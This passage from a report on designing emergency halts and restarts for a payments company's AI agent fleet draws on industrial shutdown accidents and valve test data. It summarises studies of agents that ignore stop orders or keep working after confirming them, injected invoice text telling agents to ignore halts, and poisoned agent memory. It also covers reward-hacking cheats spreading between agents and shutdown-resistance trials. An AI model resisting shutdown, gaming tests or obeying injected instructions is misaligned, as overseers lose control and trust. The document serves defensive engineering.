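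Chandy and Lamport's *Distributed Snapshots* (1985) showed how a group of programs can record their combined state consistently without stopping or sharing a clock. A program records its own state, then sends a marker along each outgoing channel before any other message. A program that receives its first marker records its own state immediately. If it then receives a message on another channel before that channel's marker, it counts the message as in transit. The combined record may describe a state that never existed, but the system could have passed through it, so no payment between programs is missing or counted twice.

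Every program has to take part in the snapshot, and a bank is unlikely to pass on its customers' markers. The company can approximate a snapshot by comparing its own log with the bank's statement up to an agreed time, but even a perfect snapshot can't reverse a payment.

In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) draw on Chandy and Lamport's model to study agents that return to a checkpoint while the outside world doesn't. In one demonstration, an agent built on the LangGraph framework sent a payment and fetched the receipt in a single step, and LangGraph saved the agent's progress only after both. A malicious receipt service could make the step fail after the money had left, so that the agent resumed from before the payment and paid again under the same approval. A badly timed halt could cause the same repeat payment without an attacker. If the company restored the whole fleet to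 a checkpoint taken ten minutes before the halt, the agents might repeat 5,000 payments, worth $2 million.

### A separate program to settle open tasks

The halted agents are a poor choice to finish the 600 open tasks, because the company would have to restore their access just after stopping them. A small, separate program with fixed rules could instead compare the gate's log with the bank's records.

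| Gate's log | Bank's records | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| No payment order | No payment | Cancels the task and releases the reserved money |
| Payment order without a result | Payment that matches the invoice | Completes the ledger entry |
| Payment order without a result | No payment yet | Checks again after the bank's time limit, then asks a person |
| Payment order, with or without a result | Wrong amount or account | Asks a person to recover the money |

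This program needs permission to read the bank's records, write to the ledger and release reservations. It doesn't need permission to pay anyone, so a mistake in its rules couldn't send more money out. It can also run after a category 0 stop, which makes an immediate halt less harmful, so operators don't have to rely as much on agents stopping gracefully.

Handing the work to a new agent is riskier, because the outcome depends on what is recorded in the old agent's history. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, froze agents in the middle of tasks, edited their histories and let other models continue. Where a database change had taken effect, 49% of tasks succeeded after a message reporting success, compared with 38% after a message reporting failure. Where the change hadn't taken effect, the false report of success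 lowered the rate from 45% to 28%.

In a second set of tests, the earlier agent had saved a wrong value. The next model got 66% of the remaining items right when it had a truthful note about the error, compared with 51% when the note was empty. Rewriting the history as though the agent had saved the correct value lowered the next model's score from 50% to 44%. If the company does use agents for the hardest repairs, it should give them the separate program's findings instead of a rewritten history.

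Some systems rely on a model for recovery. *POLAR* (2026) describes one, SagaLLM, whose compensating actions depend on model-generated logic. Zheng and colleagues propose using a small model to compare each request after a restore with a log of earlier actions. They haven't built this check, and they acknowledge that the model could misclassify requests or be deceived.

The main argument for using a model is that agents choose their own steps. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* calls it untenable to ask developers to write recovery code for every path an agent might take. This objection is serious for a fleet with hundreds of tools, but weaker for the payments company, whose agents change the outside world in only a few ways, even if their reasoning varies widely. The program needs a rule for each kind of change and can pass anything unfamiliar to a person.

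### Start-up accidents in process plants

The CSB, the US agency that investigates chemical accidents, reports that process safety incidents happen five times more often during start-up than during normal operation. The figure comes from a 1995 book that used data published in 1992. The CSB also reports that half of refining incidents occur during start-ups, shutdowns and other infrequent events. Its source is Chemical Processing's *Tame Your Transient Operations*, in which two ExxonMobil engineers write that plants typically spend less than 10% of their time in such operations. If these operations took up exactly 10% of the time and accounted for 50% of the incidents, their hourly incident rate would be nine times that of normal operation.

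These figures are rough. The engineers relied on an analysis from 1998, and they counted emergencies and leaks as transient operations, although these are likely to be incidents by definition. *Performing HAZOP of Startup/Shutdown Procedures* (2013) puts the figure for start-ups and shutdowns at about 65%. None of these sources gives the chance that a particular restart will go wrong, but they all suggest that restarting is more dangerous than routine operation.

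CCPS's *Process Safety Beacon* (2005), a safety bulletin for plant workers, attributes the danger of restarting to inexact instructions, lack of practice, equipment in an unusual condition and pressure to resume production. Operators may also be tired from the shutdown. The ExxonMobil engineers add that operators of more reliable plants get less experience of anything but normal running. The people running an agent fleet that rarely halts would have the same problem.

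A process that looks idle may still be active. At a chemical plant in Mississippi in 2002, a distillation column exploded five weeks after operators had shut it down. They thought it was isolated, but leaking steam had kept heating 1,200 gallons of raw material inside. Similarly, payments that a fleet scheduled at the bank before it was halted could still go out later in the week.

### Resetting the halt

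The tank's valve must not reopen by itself, so plants usually latch the trip until a person resets it. The reset permits a restart but doesn't begin one. The payments company needs a latch because closing the gate cuts payments to zero, which is well within any spending limit. If the gate reopened whenever payments fell below the limit, the fault would resume, the gate would close again, and the cycle would repeat.

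Before anyone resets the halt, the company should find out what condition the fleet is in. AIChE recommends that plants restarting after a long interruption record the state of each process "as found" and compare it with what the start-up plan assumes. The CSB calls for a written procedure for restarting after an emergency shutdown and a thorough review beforehand. In 2008, an explosion killed two workers at a Bayer plant in West Virginia after staff restarted a unit with a new control system without the standard review or equipment tests.

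The payments company's review would cover the open tasks, the repair on every server and a test that the gate can still close. Returning to an older version of the software before understanding the fault can make losses worse, as it did for the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012.

### Bringing agents back in stages

The company can restart a small group first and check all of its payments. Fifty agents together make five payments a minute. If the old fault is still present and affects 3% of payments, the company has to check 99 payments for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, which takes about 20 minutes. In that time the group would pay out about $40,000, including about $1,200 in wrong payments. The full fleet would pay out $4 million in the same time, about $120,000 of it wrongly. A rarer fault needs a longer trial, and a fault that occurs only under heavy load may not appear at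 all with 50 agents.

A restart can also overload the systems that the agents depend on. If all 5,000 agents try to reconnect once a second, they send 5,000 requests a second to a payment system that normally handles about eight payments a second. It rejects most of them, the agents try again, and the overload continues. Google Cloud had a similar problem in 2025, when restarting servers overloaded a database. Agents can spread out their requests by waiting for a random delay that grows after each failed attempt, and the gate can limit how many agents connect at once.

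A halt also creates a backlog. If invoices and complaints keep arriving at the usual rate, a two-hour halt leaves 60,000 transactions waiting. A fleet running 20% faster than normal reduces this backlog by 100 transactions a minute and needs ten hours to clear it. If it ran more than 50% faster, it would exceed a spending limit of $300,000 a minute and halt again. Staff might be tempted to bypass the limit until the backlog clears, but the CSB warns against bypassing critical safety devices during start-up.

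When several servers collect work from the same queue, one approval may also release several payments. Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, tested five agent frameworks and found that no two resumed work in the same way. LangGraph repeated recorded work after a crash, and CrewAI repeated completed steps, contrary to its documentation. When several processes resumed the same paused task at once, usually all of them carried out the approved action. Khan's remedy is a shared record in which only one process can claim each approval.

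### Memory that brings the fault back

Many agents save notes for later sessions, so a restarted agent may still have the instruction that caused the emergency. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a supplier's payment instructions, valid only until 30 June, saves them without the date, and in July pays an obsolete account. In tests of 24 combinations of models, harnesses and memory systems, malicious content persisted in memory in 84.2% of cases. When asked to clean up, the agents succeeded in only 56.1% of the poisoned cases, where success meant removing or neutralising the malicious content without losing any of the legitimate memories they had to keep.

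Restarting an agent may even make a bad memory more influential. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) compares Hermes, an agent that loads its saved memory at the start of every session, with OpenClaw, which reads memory only when it searches for something. In a fleet of agents like Hermes, every agent with a bad instruction in its memory would load it again on restart, before its first task.

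The company could restore memory from before the incident, but the bad instruction may have arrived weeks before anyone noticed its effects. Restoring an old copy can also bring back approvals the agent has already used. When Zheng and colleagues tried to reuse a single-use approval after a restore, a service that checked only its signature accepted it in both attempts, while a service that kept a list of used approvals rejected every reuse.

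Starting with empty memory avoids both problems but loses legitimate information, such as a supplier's new address. It also removes any record of the mistaken payments, although their effects remain. The safest approach is probably to start with empty memory, restore supplier details that staff have checked against a trusted source, and add a list of the payments made, including the wrong ones.

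## Experiments on stopping agents and on people who hear alarms

The failure rates in the calculations so far were assumptions. Researchers have measured some failure rates in the laboratory, for agents that receive a stop order and for people who must decide whether to act on an alarm.

### Stop orders that the agent has to read

In *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, Lee, Kim and Park (2025) tested whether a website's owner could stop a harmful agent by putting text on a page that the agent reads. They call this an external kill switch because it needs no access to the agent's model or harness. Their benchmark, KILLBENCH, contains 550 harmful requests in eight categories, such as collecting personal data or scanning a site for weaknesses. In the current version, they test agents built on Grok-4.3, GPT-5.2, two open models (Gemma4 and Qwen3.6) and a Qwen variant stripped of its safety training.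 They also give GPT-5.2 agents 250 harmless tasks to see whether the text stops those too.

Each halt rate in the table is the share of agents that stopped as soon as they read the text, excluding agents that had already refused the request.

| Kind of text | Average halt rate, harmful requests | Harmless tasks completed (GPT-5.2) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 79% |
| Wording found by automated search | 47.1% | 22% |
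| Command written by hand | 46.3% | 0.8% |
| Legal warning | 22.6% | 1.6% |
| Character string optimised against another model | 3.7% | 48% |

The automated wording had the best single result, stopping a Grok-4.3 agent that could also see images 98.1% of the time. But the average stop rate over all four texts ranged from 46% for GPT-5.2 to 9% for Gemma4. The legal warning stopped 73% of ordinary GPT-5.2 agents and only 0.2% of the agents without safety training. When agents had instructions to ignore stop text on web pages, even the automated wording stopped only 16% of them on average.

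The texts that worked best on harmful agents also stopped most of the harmless ones, so a high halt rate partly measures how readily a model stops for anything. The rates are also upper limits, because Lee and colleagues made sure that every agent that got as far as browsing saw the text, whereas a real agent might never open the page. They tested only web agents and ran each combination once.

A halt of this kind can't count as an independent protection layer, because the event that starts the emergency can also disable it. If hidden instructions in an invoice take over a payment agent, they can include one to ignore stop orders. Changing the model also changes how well the halt works. A company that switched from a model like GPT-5.2 to one like Gemma4 to save money could make its halt much less effective without anyone changing the halt procedure.

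Some models have interfered with shutdown in tests, according to *The Law of Stop*, which summarises more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that most of those results could equally count as evidence against widespread resistance.

Newer tests suggest that most models usually obey stop requests, but not reliably enough to serve as a final element. In *ShutdownMod* (2026), Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues inserted stop requests into recorded sessions of software work and ran 63,000 tests on seven models. The agents could check a digital signature to confirm that a request was genuine. They failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of tests, depending on the kind of work. On command-line tasks, Anthropic's Fable 5 always complied, while the open model Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply in 11.7% of tests. In the payments fleet, that failure rate would leave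 585 agents running, together moving $23,400 a minute.

Without the signature check, the failure rate on the same kind of task rose to 23% for Fable 5 and 47.5% for Qwen. About three-quarters of the agents that failed to comply kept working without refusing or asking for a delay. A company that counted refusals would miss most of these failures, so it should count payments at the bank.

An agent has good reason to distrust an unsigned order, because an attacker could have written it. Biyani and colleagues also hid fake stop orders in the files that agents read. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of 32, Fable 5 for one and Qwen for none. If stop orders are plain text, a model that reliably obeys the company may also obey a fake order from anyone who can send it an invoice. Signatures reduce this problem, but the agent still has to check the signature and then obey. Some agents confirmed that the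 order was genuine and kept working to finish their task.

The final element therefore must not need the agent's consent. The payment gate doesn't, so stop messages should only supplement it.

### Stopping one agent or all of them

Most faults in the payments fleet affect every copy, but suppose one starts in a single agent, which discovers that splitting a large invoice into small payments gets it past an approval limit. Stopping that agent leaves the method in its work log, where the other agents can still read it.

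In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) used 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to measure how cheating spreads. The agents received programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty, so that only code written to fool the test could pass. They were told not to write such code. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated, compared with 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" in a shared record.

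An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw them in the record still cheated. Where a cheat had been accepted, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. In both cases the cheat stayed in the record, so other agents could still learn from it how to pass the test.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 others always submitted honest code. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On one problem, the share that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When the honest agents posted warnings, the share in that later round was 12%.

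Stopping the planted agent after that first round would probably have achieved little. About 21 of the 191 ordinary agents in a network had already cheated, although only six could have seen the planted code. The rest must have started on their own. A separate experiment suggests one reason is that agents cheat more when they see honest teammates fail.

For the payments company, this favours stopping every agent that reads the same log or memory, and cleaning that record before restarting any of them. It also favours restarting them in fresh sessions. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat and then moved to a new problem in the same conversation cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32% respectively. Agents that share no record could keep working, unless they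 have the same fault for another reason.

None of these experiments included a halt, and Vaid leaves open whether deleting a rejected cheat would stop the spread. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and most of the agents ran on a single OpenAI model. In the networks, none of 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, though Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. How quickly a company has to widen a halt may therefore depend on its model and the work.

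### Which agent raises the alarm?

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found that teams of agents are often worse than one agent working alone at noticing when the system as a whole is doing harm. In their main task, agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had to catch nearly all the cases and also keep costs low, and couldn't fully do both. Some runs used one agent, and others used a manager and eight programmers, all on the same model. There were around 30 runs for each combination of model and team design. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two.

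The researchers attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program or to fix a harm they found outside their own part. Differences in testing, finding harm and trying to fix it statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. In a second task, a news recommender, the gaps were smaller and this explanation fitted less well.

Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file, raised the sepsis detection rate by 26 percentage points over the ordinary team, averaged across models. Adding a written safety specification brought the gain to 32 points. Group chat and mutual review didn't reliably help. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, so the size of the effect may differ with other models.

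In the payments fleet, each agent handles its own invoices and none is responsible for the total. The company could assign one agent to compare the fleet's payments with the bank's records, and let it close the gate but not open it. That agent would still tend to miss the same things as the other agents, so it would supplement the fixed spending limit, not replace it.

### How people respond to alarms that are often false

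A monitor that watches thousands of agents can raise a great many alarms. In *ReplayRCA* (2026), AI supervisors watching other agents work raised false alarms on 8% of successful runs by weaker agents and 18% of those by a stronger one. Even at 8%, a supervisor that checked every transaction in the payments fleet would raise 40 false alarms a minute. The alarm in *CURA* (2026) also gave three times as many false alarms on a more advanced model's runs at the same threshold.

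People who hear many false alarms stop responding, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the alarm's reliability, so they answered roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. The rest answered nearly all or nearly none.

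*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four experiments with 256 people in a simulated chemical-plant control room. In the first, 56 students couldn't check whether an alarm was true. With practice, they answered about 16% of alarms when 10% were true, and nearly all when 70% or 90% were. The share of alarms that were true explained about half of the variation between people (a partial eta squared of 0.54). The average response rates resembled probability matching, in which people answer alarms about as often as the alarms are true, but individuals differed. Of the 35 students whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them.

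Matching would be expensive at the payments company, where the bank's records confirm that 16% of alarms are real. If an operator acted on only 16% of alarms, the company would lose about $31 million a year, compared with $4.9 million if the operator acted on every one. A 16% response rate would also be far below the 90% that plants typically assume.

The students had better reasons to ignore alarms than the operator would. Manzey and colleagues awarded two points for each correct decision and deducted two for each wrong one, so the best strategy was to ignore any alarm that was probably false. For the payments company, a missed emergency costs 40 times as much as a false halt. People might respond to alarms more often if they knew that, but the experiment didn't vary the stakes. With a written rule to halt on every confirmed alarm, the operator wouldn't have to judge the odds.

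In the second experiment, participants could look up the data behind an alarm, and the cry-wolf effect was much smaller. It stayed small when checking took more effort, but giving participants another task affected the result. This is a good argument for showing the bank's figures beside the alarm and for not giving the person on call other work during an incident.

People's responses to warnings don't always depend on how reliable the warnings are. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* reports experiments in which participants ignored warnings of both high and low reliability. It also cites driving-simulator studies in which people complied about equally often despite different rates of false alarms.

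### People who supervise AI agents

Agents sometimes make mistakes that set off no alarm. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to complete programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes made mistakes the automatic checks didn't catch. Participants found and fixed the mistake in 28 of 71 tasks. In 79% of the failures with a valid rating, they rated their confidence in the finished work at 4 or 5 out of 5. A manager who sees no warnings on a dashboard could easily feel just as confident.

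A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. They caught 12 of 24 hidden mistakes in the task right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The samples are small and the tasks varied in difficulty, although the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty. Better displays may not be enough either. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites user studies in which an interface designed to help people find agents' errors improved their confidence more than their accuracy.

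Writing rules in advance can help, but only if the rules settle what to do. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its instructions. People who approved each action separately blocked 60% of those seven. People who first wrote standing rules blocked about 20 percentage points fewer (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). They had chosen "ask me" for 81% of their rules, and when the agent asked, they approved two-thirds of the actions they should have blocked. The payments company's emergency plan has the same weakness if it says "consult the duty manager" where it could say "halt".

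Too many approval requests can also lead people to turn the requests off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and in 80 of them the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically.

### From the laboratory to a fleet

The students in the control-room experiment made 100 decisions in about 13 minutes, after practising with feedback and learning exactly how reliable the alarm was. The payments company's managers might see two real emergencies a year and would have only a rough idea of how often the monitor is right. The students had five seconds to respond to each alarm and could lose only a few euros. A manager can delay the decision, as some have in real incidents, and may have to justify a false halt to customers and superiors. Higher stakes could make people more attentive or more reluctant to act, and these experiments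 can't show which effect is stronger.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Biyani and colleagues found that outside judges were much less likely to recognise scenarios as tests when they were built from real developers' sessions than when they were built from benchmarks. Compliance differed between the two kinds of test, but not in a consistent direction.

Nearly all the stopping experiments measured one agent at a time, which is the main gap in the evidence for fleets. If agents ignore a stop order in 1% of such tests, the company can't tell whether 50 of its 5,000 agents would carry on after every halt, or all 5,000 after one halt in 100. To find out, it would have to halt the whole fleet repeatedly under realistic load. To be 95% confident that fewer than one such halt in 1,000 fails, it would need about 3,000 successes in a row, which would take more than 57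 years of weekly drills.

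## Test records and accidents from industrial shutdown systems

One company would need decades of drills to measure how often its emergency halt fails. Norway's offshore industry can measure failure rates sooner by pooling tests from all its platforms. Every company producing oil or gas on the Norwegian continental shelf reports its routine tests of safety equipment, and the national regulator, Havtil (2026), has published the 2025 results.

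| Equipment | What it does | Failed tests, 2025 | Long-run average | Industry norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riser shutdown valve, closing test | Cuts the platform off from a pipeline | 1.3% | 2.0% | 1% |
| Riser shutdown valve, leak test | Seals once closed | 1.6% | 1.5% | 1% |
| Blowdown valve | Releases gas safely from process equipment | 1.4% | 2.0% | 1% |
| Downhole safety valve | Closes the well below the surface | 1.9% | 2.5% | 2% |
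| Gas detector | Raises the alarm | 0.5% | 0.6% | 1% |
| Fire detector | Raises the alarm | 0.2% | 0.3% | 1% |

These are averages across facilities, so a platform with few tests counts as much as one with many. The share of failed tests is about twice the probability of failure on demand (PFD), since a hidden fault lasts, on average, half the time between tests. If the tests find every fault, riser valves that fail 1.3% of their closing tests would fail to close in about 0.65% of emergencies.

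The valves failed about three to ten times as often as the detectors. If agent fleets follow the same pattern, a drill that only raises an alarm and checks that someone sees it would not test the less reliable part of the system.

The average facility ran only 12 closing tests on its riser valves in 2025, so a single failure gave it a failure rate of 8%. If every valve failed 1% of its tests, chance would put about eight of the 70 facilities outside the norm each year. Six were outside it in 2025, which is little evidence that their valves were worse than the others. Long-run averages are more informative, and by that measure 30 facilities were outside the norm.

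Some scheduled work also doesn't get done. Havtil reports that the total backlog of preventive maintenance on fixed facilities nearly doubled in a year. The backlog of safety-critical maintenance fell somewhat, but several facilities still missed their own schedules for that work.

### Failure rates from maintenance records

Engineers who design a new shutdown system need failure rates, and many in Norway take them from *Reliability Data for Safety Equipment*, a handbook by the research institute SINTEF. For the current edition (Ottermo, Hauge and Håbrekke, 2021), equipment experts and platform staff reviewed about 30,000 maintenance records by hand. For each failure, they decided whether it was dangerous and whether anyone could have noticed it without a test or an emergency.

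On ten facilities, 1,846 shutdown valves above the waterline had 248 dangerous undetected failures between 2006 and 2019. The best estimate of the failure rate is 2.3 per million hours, or about 0.02 a year, which is one hidden failure per valve every 50 years. The rate of 0.1 a year assumed earlier for the payment gate is five times as high.

The 90% confidence interval for the average is narrow, from 2.1 to 2.6, but the rates at individual facilities ran from 1.1 to 6.9. The largest valves failed about five times as often as the smallest. A company that used the average to estimate the failure rate of its own valves could easily be wrong by a factor of three.

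The handbook also gives less weight to outliers. Ottermo and colleagues counted each failure as a quarter of one if it came from a facility with far more failures than the others, typically because one systematic cause kept recurring or the records were doubtful. Counting all 248 failures in full would raise the rate to 2.7. The adjustment is reasonable for designing a typical platform. In an agent fleet, though, a single recurring cause is likely to be the main kind of failure, so an average calculated this way would give too little weight to the failures that matter most.

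The beta factor is even less certain. For shutdown valves, the field study by Hauge and colleagues suggested 12%, and the 2021 handbook uses 8%. In the field study, 68 of 279 hidden failures belonged to 12 shared events. That share, 24%, is one estimate of beta, and two other methods gave 10% and 16% from the same records. Estimates for single installations ranged from 5% to 40%.

The causes of the shared failures are more useful to a fleet's owner than the percentages. Most of the failures that Hauge and colleagues list came from mistakes in design, selection or installation, which software has too. Valves and payment gates therefore differ less than people usually assume when they think of rust and worn springs. Badly designed hydraulic connections made 19 valves close too slowly. Another 11 were the wrong type, built to open on loss of power when they should have closed. Two failed because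 someone mounted their control valves wrongly during a modification. Staff had often missed the connection between such failures, even when the same fault recurred in test after test.

The payments company could keep similar records. After every drill, it could note which agents stopped, how long they took, what failed, how anyone found out, and whether the same cause could affect another part of the halt. But the company has only one gate, while the handbook covers 1,846 valves. A supplier that sells the same gate to hundreds of customers is much better placed to pool results.

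### Why a test can flatter a valve

A shutdown valve can close on command and still fail in other ways. The field study's breakdown of 266 hidden failures of shutdown valves, excluding riser valves, shows how much the failures a test finds depend on what the tester measures.

| Failure | Share of failures | Equivalent in the payments fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Closes too slowly | 58% | The gate takes ten minutes to start refusing payments |
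| Doesn't close | 38% | The gate ignores the order |
| Leaks when closed | 5% | A few payments still get through |

A tester who recorded only whether the valve closed would have missed more than 60% of these failures. A company makes the same mistake if it ends its halt drill when the dashboard turns red. It should time the halt and count the payments that leave the bank afterwards.

Test conditions also matter. Pipeline pressure normally helped four of the valves in the field study to close. They seemed to work until someone tested them without that pressure, and then they couldn't close. A real emergency might happen with or without the pressure.

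Published test results can also make valves look more reliable than they are. Ottermo and colleagues warn that the regulator's figures come mainly from scheduled tests and normally leave out failures that staff discover at other times. Valve faults are often found between tests, so failure rates based on these figures may be too low. The payments company would also underestimate its failure rate if it counted only failures found in monthly drills and left out the expired gate certificate that an engineer happened to notice between drills.

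### Moving the valve part of the way

The handbook's breakdown of dangerous failures allows a rough estimate of the share that a partial-stroke test can reveal. Valves that don't close account for 45%, valves that close too slowly for 40% and leaks for 15%. A partial stroke can't reveal leaks, because the valve never reaches its seat. If it reveals every valve that won't close and half of the slow ones, it catches 65% of dangerous failures.

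With a full test once a year and no partial tests, a valve with the handbook's failure rate has a PFD of about 0.010. Adding a monthly partial stroke lowers this to 0.004. With these partial strokes, the plant could instead wait about 2.7 years between full tests and keep the PFD at 0.010. The longer interval appeals to managers because every full test reduces production, but it leaves leaks and many slow valves undiscovered for longer.

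The assumption that the test catches every valve that won't close is also optimistic. Dirt near the seat can stop a valve in the last part of its travel, which a partial stroke doesn't reach. Some partial-stroke devices move the valve without using the small solenoid valve that a real trip depends on, so they don't test the solenoid. The handbook's failure rate leaves out the solenoid too. The test can also cause a spurious trip if the valve moves further than intended.

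Halting 50 randomly chosen agents is the fleet's version of a partial-stroke test, but it has a further limit. A partial-stroke test partly closes the same valve that must close in an emergency, while halting 50 agents tests only a sample of the fleet. That sample can't include forgotten agents missing from the list it is drawn from, and those are the agents most likely to escape a halt.

### Salem: a manual stop hid the failed automatic one

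Unlike test records, accident reports cover only systems that failed, so investigators can't use them to estimate how common such failures are. But investigators can show in detail how a fault persisted through years of testing.

At the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey, an electric current held the control rods above the reactor core. Two breakers carried the current, and opening either one would drop the rods and stop the reactor. Each breaker had two devices that could open it. The undervoltage attachment released a latch when the protection system cut its power, so it followed the de-energise-to-trip principle. The shunt trip needed power to act, and only the operators' manual switch triggered it. The plant's safety analysis did not assume that the shunt trip would work.

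On 22 February 1983, while Unit 1 was starting up at 20% power, the protection system signalled a trip and neither breaker opened. An operator tripped the reactor by hand so quickly that nobody noticed the failure. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the plant's investigation concentrated on why a manual trip had been necessary. The reactor went back into service. Three days later, at 12% power, both breakers failed again, and the manual trip came after 25 seconds. When NRC staff asked questions the next day, the company looked again at the computer printout for 22 February and found the record of the first failure.

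In *Salem Restart Evaluation*, Dircks (1983) attributed the failures mainly to wear, made worse by poor lubrication and maintenance. The plant had done no preventive maintenance on the breakers since installing them. The breakers were also missing from the list staff used to decide which work needed quality checks, so when one failed at the plant's other reactor in January, staff treated the maintenance that followed as unrelated to safety.

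Staff tested the undervoltage attachment on each breaker only once every two months. Every week they also opened the breakers with the shunt trip, which did not test the undervoltage attachment and may have worn it out faster. A recent successful trip did not guarantee that the breakers would work the next time, since both had worked in real trips on 20 February, two days before they failed.

Investigators struggled to reproduce the fault because someone had lubricated the failed parts after the event. The NRC's staff later required the plant to report any measurement outside its limits before correcting it.

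The plant also had to test the undervoltage attachment, the shunt trip and the manual switches separately before each start-up, unless it had done so in the previous 24 hours. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #106* puts the fine for running the reactor with broken breakers at $850,000, the largest the NRC had imposed until then. In July 1983, the NRC's *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events* extended the agency's demands to every US reactor. An ATWS is an expected disturbance in which the reactor fails to shut down. One major change made the automatic signal operate the shunt trip as well, giving each breaker two different ways to open.

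Another proposal was to give reactors of Salem's type an entirely separate shutdown system. In an NRC meeting record, W. Kerr asked how more equipment would address a problem caused by poor maintenance and poor management. His objection has some merit, because people who neglect one system may also neglect a second. But the shunt trips worked both times, even though they were on the same neglected breakers. A second device that works differently can help even where management is bad, although nobody should rely on it.

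For the payments company, the equivalent of 22 February is a manager who notices strange payments and closes the gate by hand. Reviewers then investigate what went wrong with the payments, but not why the automatic limit of $300,000 a minute hadn't already closed the gate. The company should therefore check after every halt, including false ones, whether each automatic part acted when it should have, before restarting the fleet. This takes little effort and makes each halt a test under real conditions.

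The comparison is weak on how the failures happen. Friction let Salem's breakers work on one day and fail on another, but a coding error in a gate usually recurs under the same conditions, so a drill that ran the faulty code path would probably reveal it. Intermittent software faults more often come from heavy load or unlucky timing, and there is no obvious equivalent of cleaning and lubrication to prevent them.

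### Buncefield: the test that disabled the switch

The Buncefield fuel depot had a gauge on each tank and a separate high-level switch that should have cut off the supply automatically. The COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, published after the criminal trials, explains how both failed on the same night.

Tank 912 began receiving petrol on the evening of 10 December 2005. At 3:05 the next morning its gauge stuck, and the reading on the control-room screen stopped rising. All three of the gauge's alarms depended on that reading, so none sounded. The high-level switch didn't act either. Petrol began spilling from the roof at 5:37, and a cloud of vapour spread until it exploded just after 6:00. The explosion injured more than 40 people but killed nobody.

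Raising the switch's test lever set off the alarm circuit just as rising petrol would. The lever then had to return to the horizontal position, where a padlock held it. Some customers used the lowest position to detect a low fuel level, but on this tank that position disabled the switch. The contractor that installed the switch thought the padlock was only there to prevent tampering and left it off, so after each test the lever was either in the disabled position or free to fall into it.

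A test could thus correctly show that the alarm circuit worked but leave the switch unable to work afterwards. Testing more often wouldn't have helped. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) adds that the switch passed maintenance tests while operating staff said it didn't work.

The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, and supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle again. They didn't always log the fault, and the operations manager didn't know how often it happened. Because the gauge was unreliable, the depot depended more on the switch, but nobody in charge considered the two weaknesses together.

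A third safeguard, a red emergency stop button on the display, was supposed to close the valves on all the tanks. Nobody had ever connected it, and several supervisors didn't know that. For two of the three incoming pipelines, including the one filling Tank 912, the remaining ways to stop the flow included telephoning another terminal.

The manufacturer later added a pin that kept the lever from dropping below the horizontal. This was better than telling people to remember the padlock, because it removed the dangerous position. The Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board's *Recommendations on the design and operation of fuel storage sites* called for high-integrity systems to keep fuel in its tanks, and the standards that industry and regulators agreed in 2009 set out how to provide them.

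The payments company could easily build its own version of the test lever. Suppose the gate has a drill mode, in which it logs the payments it would have refused but lets them through so that suppliers still get paid. If staff forget to switch drill mode off, the gate will stop nothing, yet every later drill will pass. A drill mode that ends automatically after ten minutes would serve the same purpose as the manufacturer's pin. Each drill should also end with a test of the gate in its normal mode, such as ordering a stop for one dummy agent and checking that the gate refuses its payment.

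A newer version of the depot's gauge system could have raised an alarm when a tank was filling but its measured level stayed the same. The company can check its monitor the same way. If the bank reports 500 payments a minute but the monitor's total hasn't changed for two minutes, something is wrong with the monitor.

Both remedies are easier to apply in software than they were at the depot. A program can check the gate's settings every minute, whereas someone at the depot would have had to climb a tank to look at the lever. But a fleet allows less time to respond. About two and a half hours passed between the gauge sticking and the first spill, while a faulty fleet would start losing money in the first minute.

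### Deepwater Horizon: hidden faults in both control pods

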